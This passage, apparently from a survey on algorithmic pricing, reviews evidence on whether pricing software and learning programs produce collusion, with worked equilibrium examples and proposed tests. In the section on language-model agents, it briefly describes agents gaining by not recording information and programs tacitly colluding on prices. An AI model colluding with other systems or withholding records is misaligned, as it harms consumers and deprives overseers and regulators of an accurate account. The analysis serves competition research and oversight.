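This pattern doesn't show that the programs learned to collude. Brown and MacKay point out that the stations may instead have committed to automatic responses, which can keep prices high without a collusive scheme. Competing stations may also have bought the same program, which could pass information between them or make similar choices. Clark and Ershov note that nobody outside the firms can see which program a station uses, and recommend that competition authorities take a census.

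It is also unclear whether the stations were in equilibrium. Assad and colleagues measured margins and responses to rivals, but not the profit a station would have earned under a different pricing rule. Even the effect on profit depends on sales, which the public price records do not include. A station that raised its margin by 15 percent and lost 15 percent of its customers would earn about 2 percent less.

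### High prices from speed alone

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019.

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Products with a price change on an average day | Average price of the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | 37% | – |
| B | Any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day | 0.8% | 10% higher |
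| D | Once a week | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week | 2% | 33% higher |

The fast retailers responded to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13 percent more often than usual, and B did so 34 percent more often. If all three had been reacting to the same change in costs, A and B would normally have moved before D. Brown and MacKay found no sign that they did.

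They explain the prices with a model in which no firm colludes. A fast firm can always respond to a slow firm's price, and its program makes that response automatic. The slow firm knows that a price cut will bring its rival's price down too, so it has less reason to cut.

In the market from the eighth section, both firms charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 if they set prices at the same time. Suppose instead that firm 2's program instantly plays a best response to whatever firm 1 charges. Firm 1 then earns the most by charging 1.64, and firm 2 responds with 1.54. Firm 1 earns 0.237 and firm 2 earns 0.295. Both prices are higher than before. Firm 2, the faster firm, earns more and charges less, which matches the order of prices in the table.

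Brown and MacKay fitted a fuller version of the model to the five retailers. It implies prices 5 percent higher and profits 10 percent higher than if all five had set prices at the same time. These figures are model estimates, not measurements from a market in which pricing speeds changed. With only five retailers, the price gaps could also reflect differences in costs or in the customers they attract. The data are consistent with automatic reactions, and the model does not require learning.

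In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay let the slow firm learn from only its own prices and profits. It moves its price in whichever direction raises its profit. Two firms that set prices at the same time would reach competitive prices this way. But if the fast firm instantly copies every price, the slow firm's profit rises with its price up to 1.92, the price that maximises joint profit in the eighth section's market. The slow firm therefore learns a best response to its rival's rule without having any beliefs about the rival. This result is theoretical, but it shows that one adaptive firm and one fixed rule can produce prices that look like collusion between two learners.

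Some field evidence also suggests that unequal speed softens competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers before and after an antitrust settlement cut off one firm's access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices. Competition weakened and margins rose. Byrne and colleagues argue that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices in effect commits itself to its own prices. In the German case, by contrast, margins in small markets did not rise when only some stations adopted the software. The two cases are not directly comparable, since the German stations all had access to public price data.

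Petrol firms can also coordinate without learning software. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes seven years of data from Melbourne, where large retailers shared prices through a private platform and margins rose by about 30 percent. A rise in margins is therefore weak evidence of learned collusion unless researchers compare firms with the same data but different software.

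### Software that lowers prices

Automated pricing can also make competition fiercer. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of an e-commerce market, found that sellers cut their prices by about 17 percent when they started using repricing software, and that market prices fell by about 10 percent. Many such programs undercut the cheapest rival, and two of them can drive a price down to cost. Software suppliers responded to these price wars by designing "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. The study found that these strategies do raise prices again, but the change came from the designers and doesn't show whether the programs themselves learned.

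Sellers on Amazon also bid for advertising space in search results. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman study prices and bids together in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025). According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, they repeated nearly 2,400 product searches and found that prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options. One possible reason is that programs learn to bid less against each other, which lowers sellers' costs and lets them charge less. Shoppers would then gain from collusion over advertising. But search results don't show sellers' profits, so the lower prices could also come from ordinary competition.

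### Trading programs and language-model agents

Hadfield and Koh cite 2024 trading simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which learning programs sometimes traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck. The programs then stopped trading aggressively, and all of them settled on cautious trading that kept their joint profits high. This resembles the self-confirming equilibria described in the sixth section. In a real market, an observer could not detect the programs' mistake about aggressive trading from the trades alone.

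There is even less evidence on language-model agents. Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025 that there were few ways to evaluate how AI agents perform when they interact with each other. They also describe features of such agents that would complicate field studies. For example, an agent might gain by choosing not to record some information, much as the petrol retailer without price data became committed to its own price. A researcher therefore could not assume that a gap in such an agent's memory was a fault.

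AI agents may also buy things for people. Hadfield and Koh explain that shoppers' mistakes have little effect on market prices if each shopper is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Agents built on the same language model are likely to make the same mistakes. Sellers' programs could then learn to exploit them, and the sellers' profits would not reflect what the human customers wanted.

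### Turning observations into tests

A test of equilibrium needs a record of payoffs, knowledge of the programs and trial deviations. Payoff records alone can mislead. In the example with one fast firm, firm 1 charges 1.64 and earns 0.237 while firm 2 charges 1.54. If firm 1 cut its price to 1.50, firm 2 would respond and firm 1 would earn 0.228. An analyst who holds firm 2's price fixed will calculate that firm 1 would earn 0.254 from the same cut, and will conclude that the market is out of equilibrium.

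A live trial avoids this mistake because the rival can respond. The firm or platform would change the price at randomly chosen times, hold each price long enough for rivals to react, and compare total profits. Small differences take a long time to detect. If daily profit varies by 20 percent around its average, a trial would need about 400 days at each price to reliably detect the 4 percent loss in this example. Running the trial on ten similar products with independent sales would reduce this to about 40 days.

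If the rival is learning, the trial also becomes part of its training data and may change how it behaves afterwards. A researcher who has a copy of the program and its update rule can restart it from the same state for every trial, and can also switch learning off. If the frozen program still responds to a price cut with one of its own, the response is part of its current policy. If it responds only when learning is on, the original cut has changed its estimates. Clark and Ershov suggest a related test in which regulators run programs in simulated markets before firms deploy them and flag those that punish price cuts. The weak point of such tests is the simulated customers, whose behaviour must be estimated from real sales.

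The deviation must also change the agent's strategy, not just its action. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read each other's code. Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the fifth section once, and each cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. If a researcher forces one agent to defect but leaves its code alone, the other still cooperates, and defecting appears to raise the payoff from 3 to 5. An agent that switched to a program that defects would have different code, so the other agent would defect too, and the agent that switched would earn 1.
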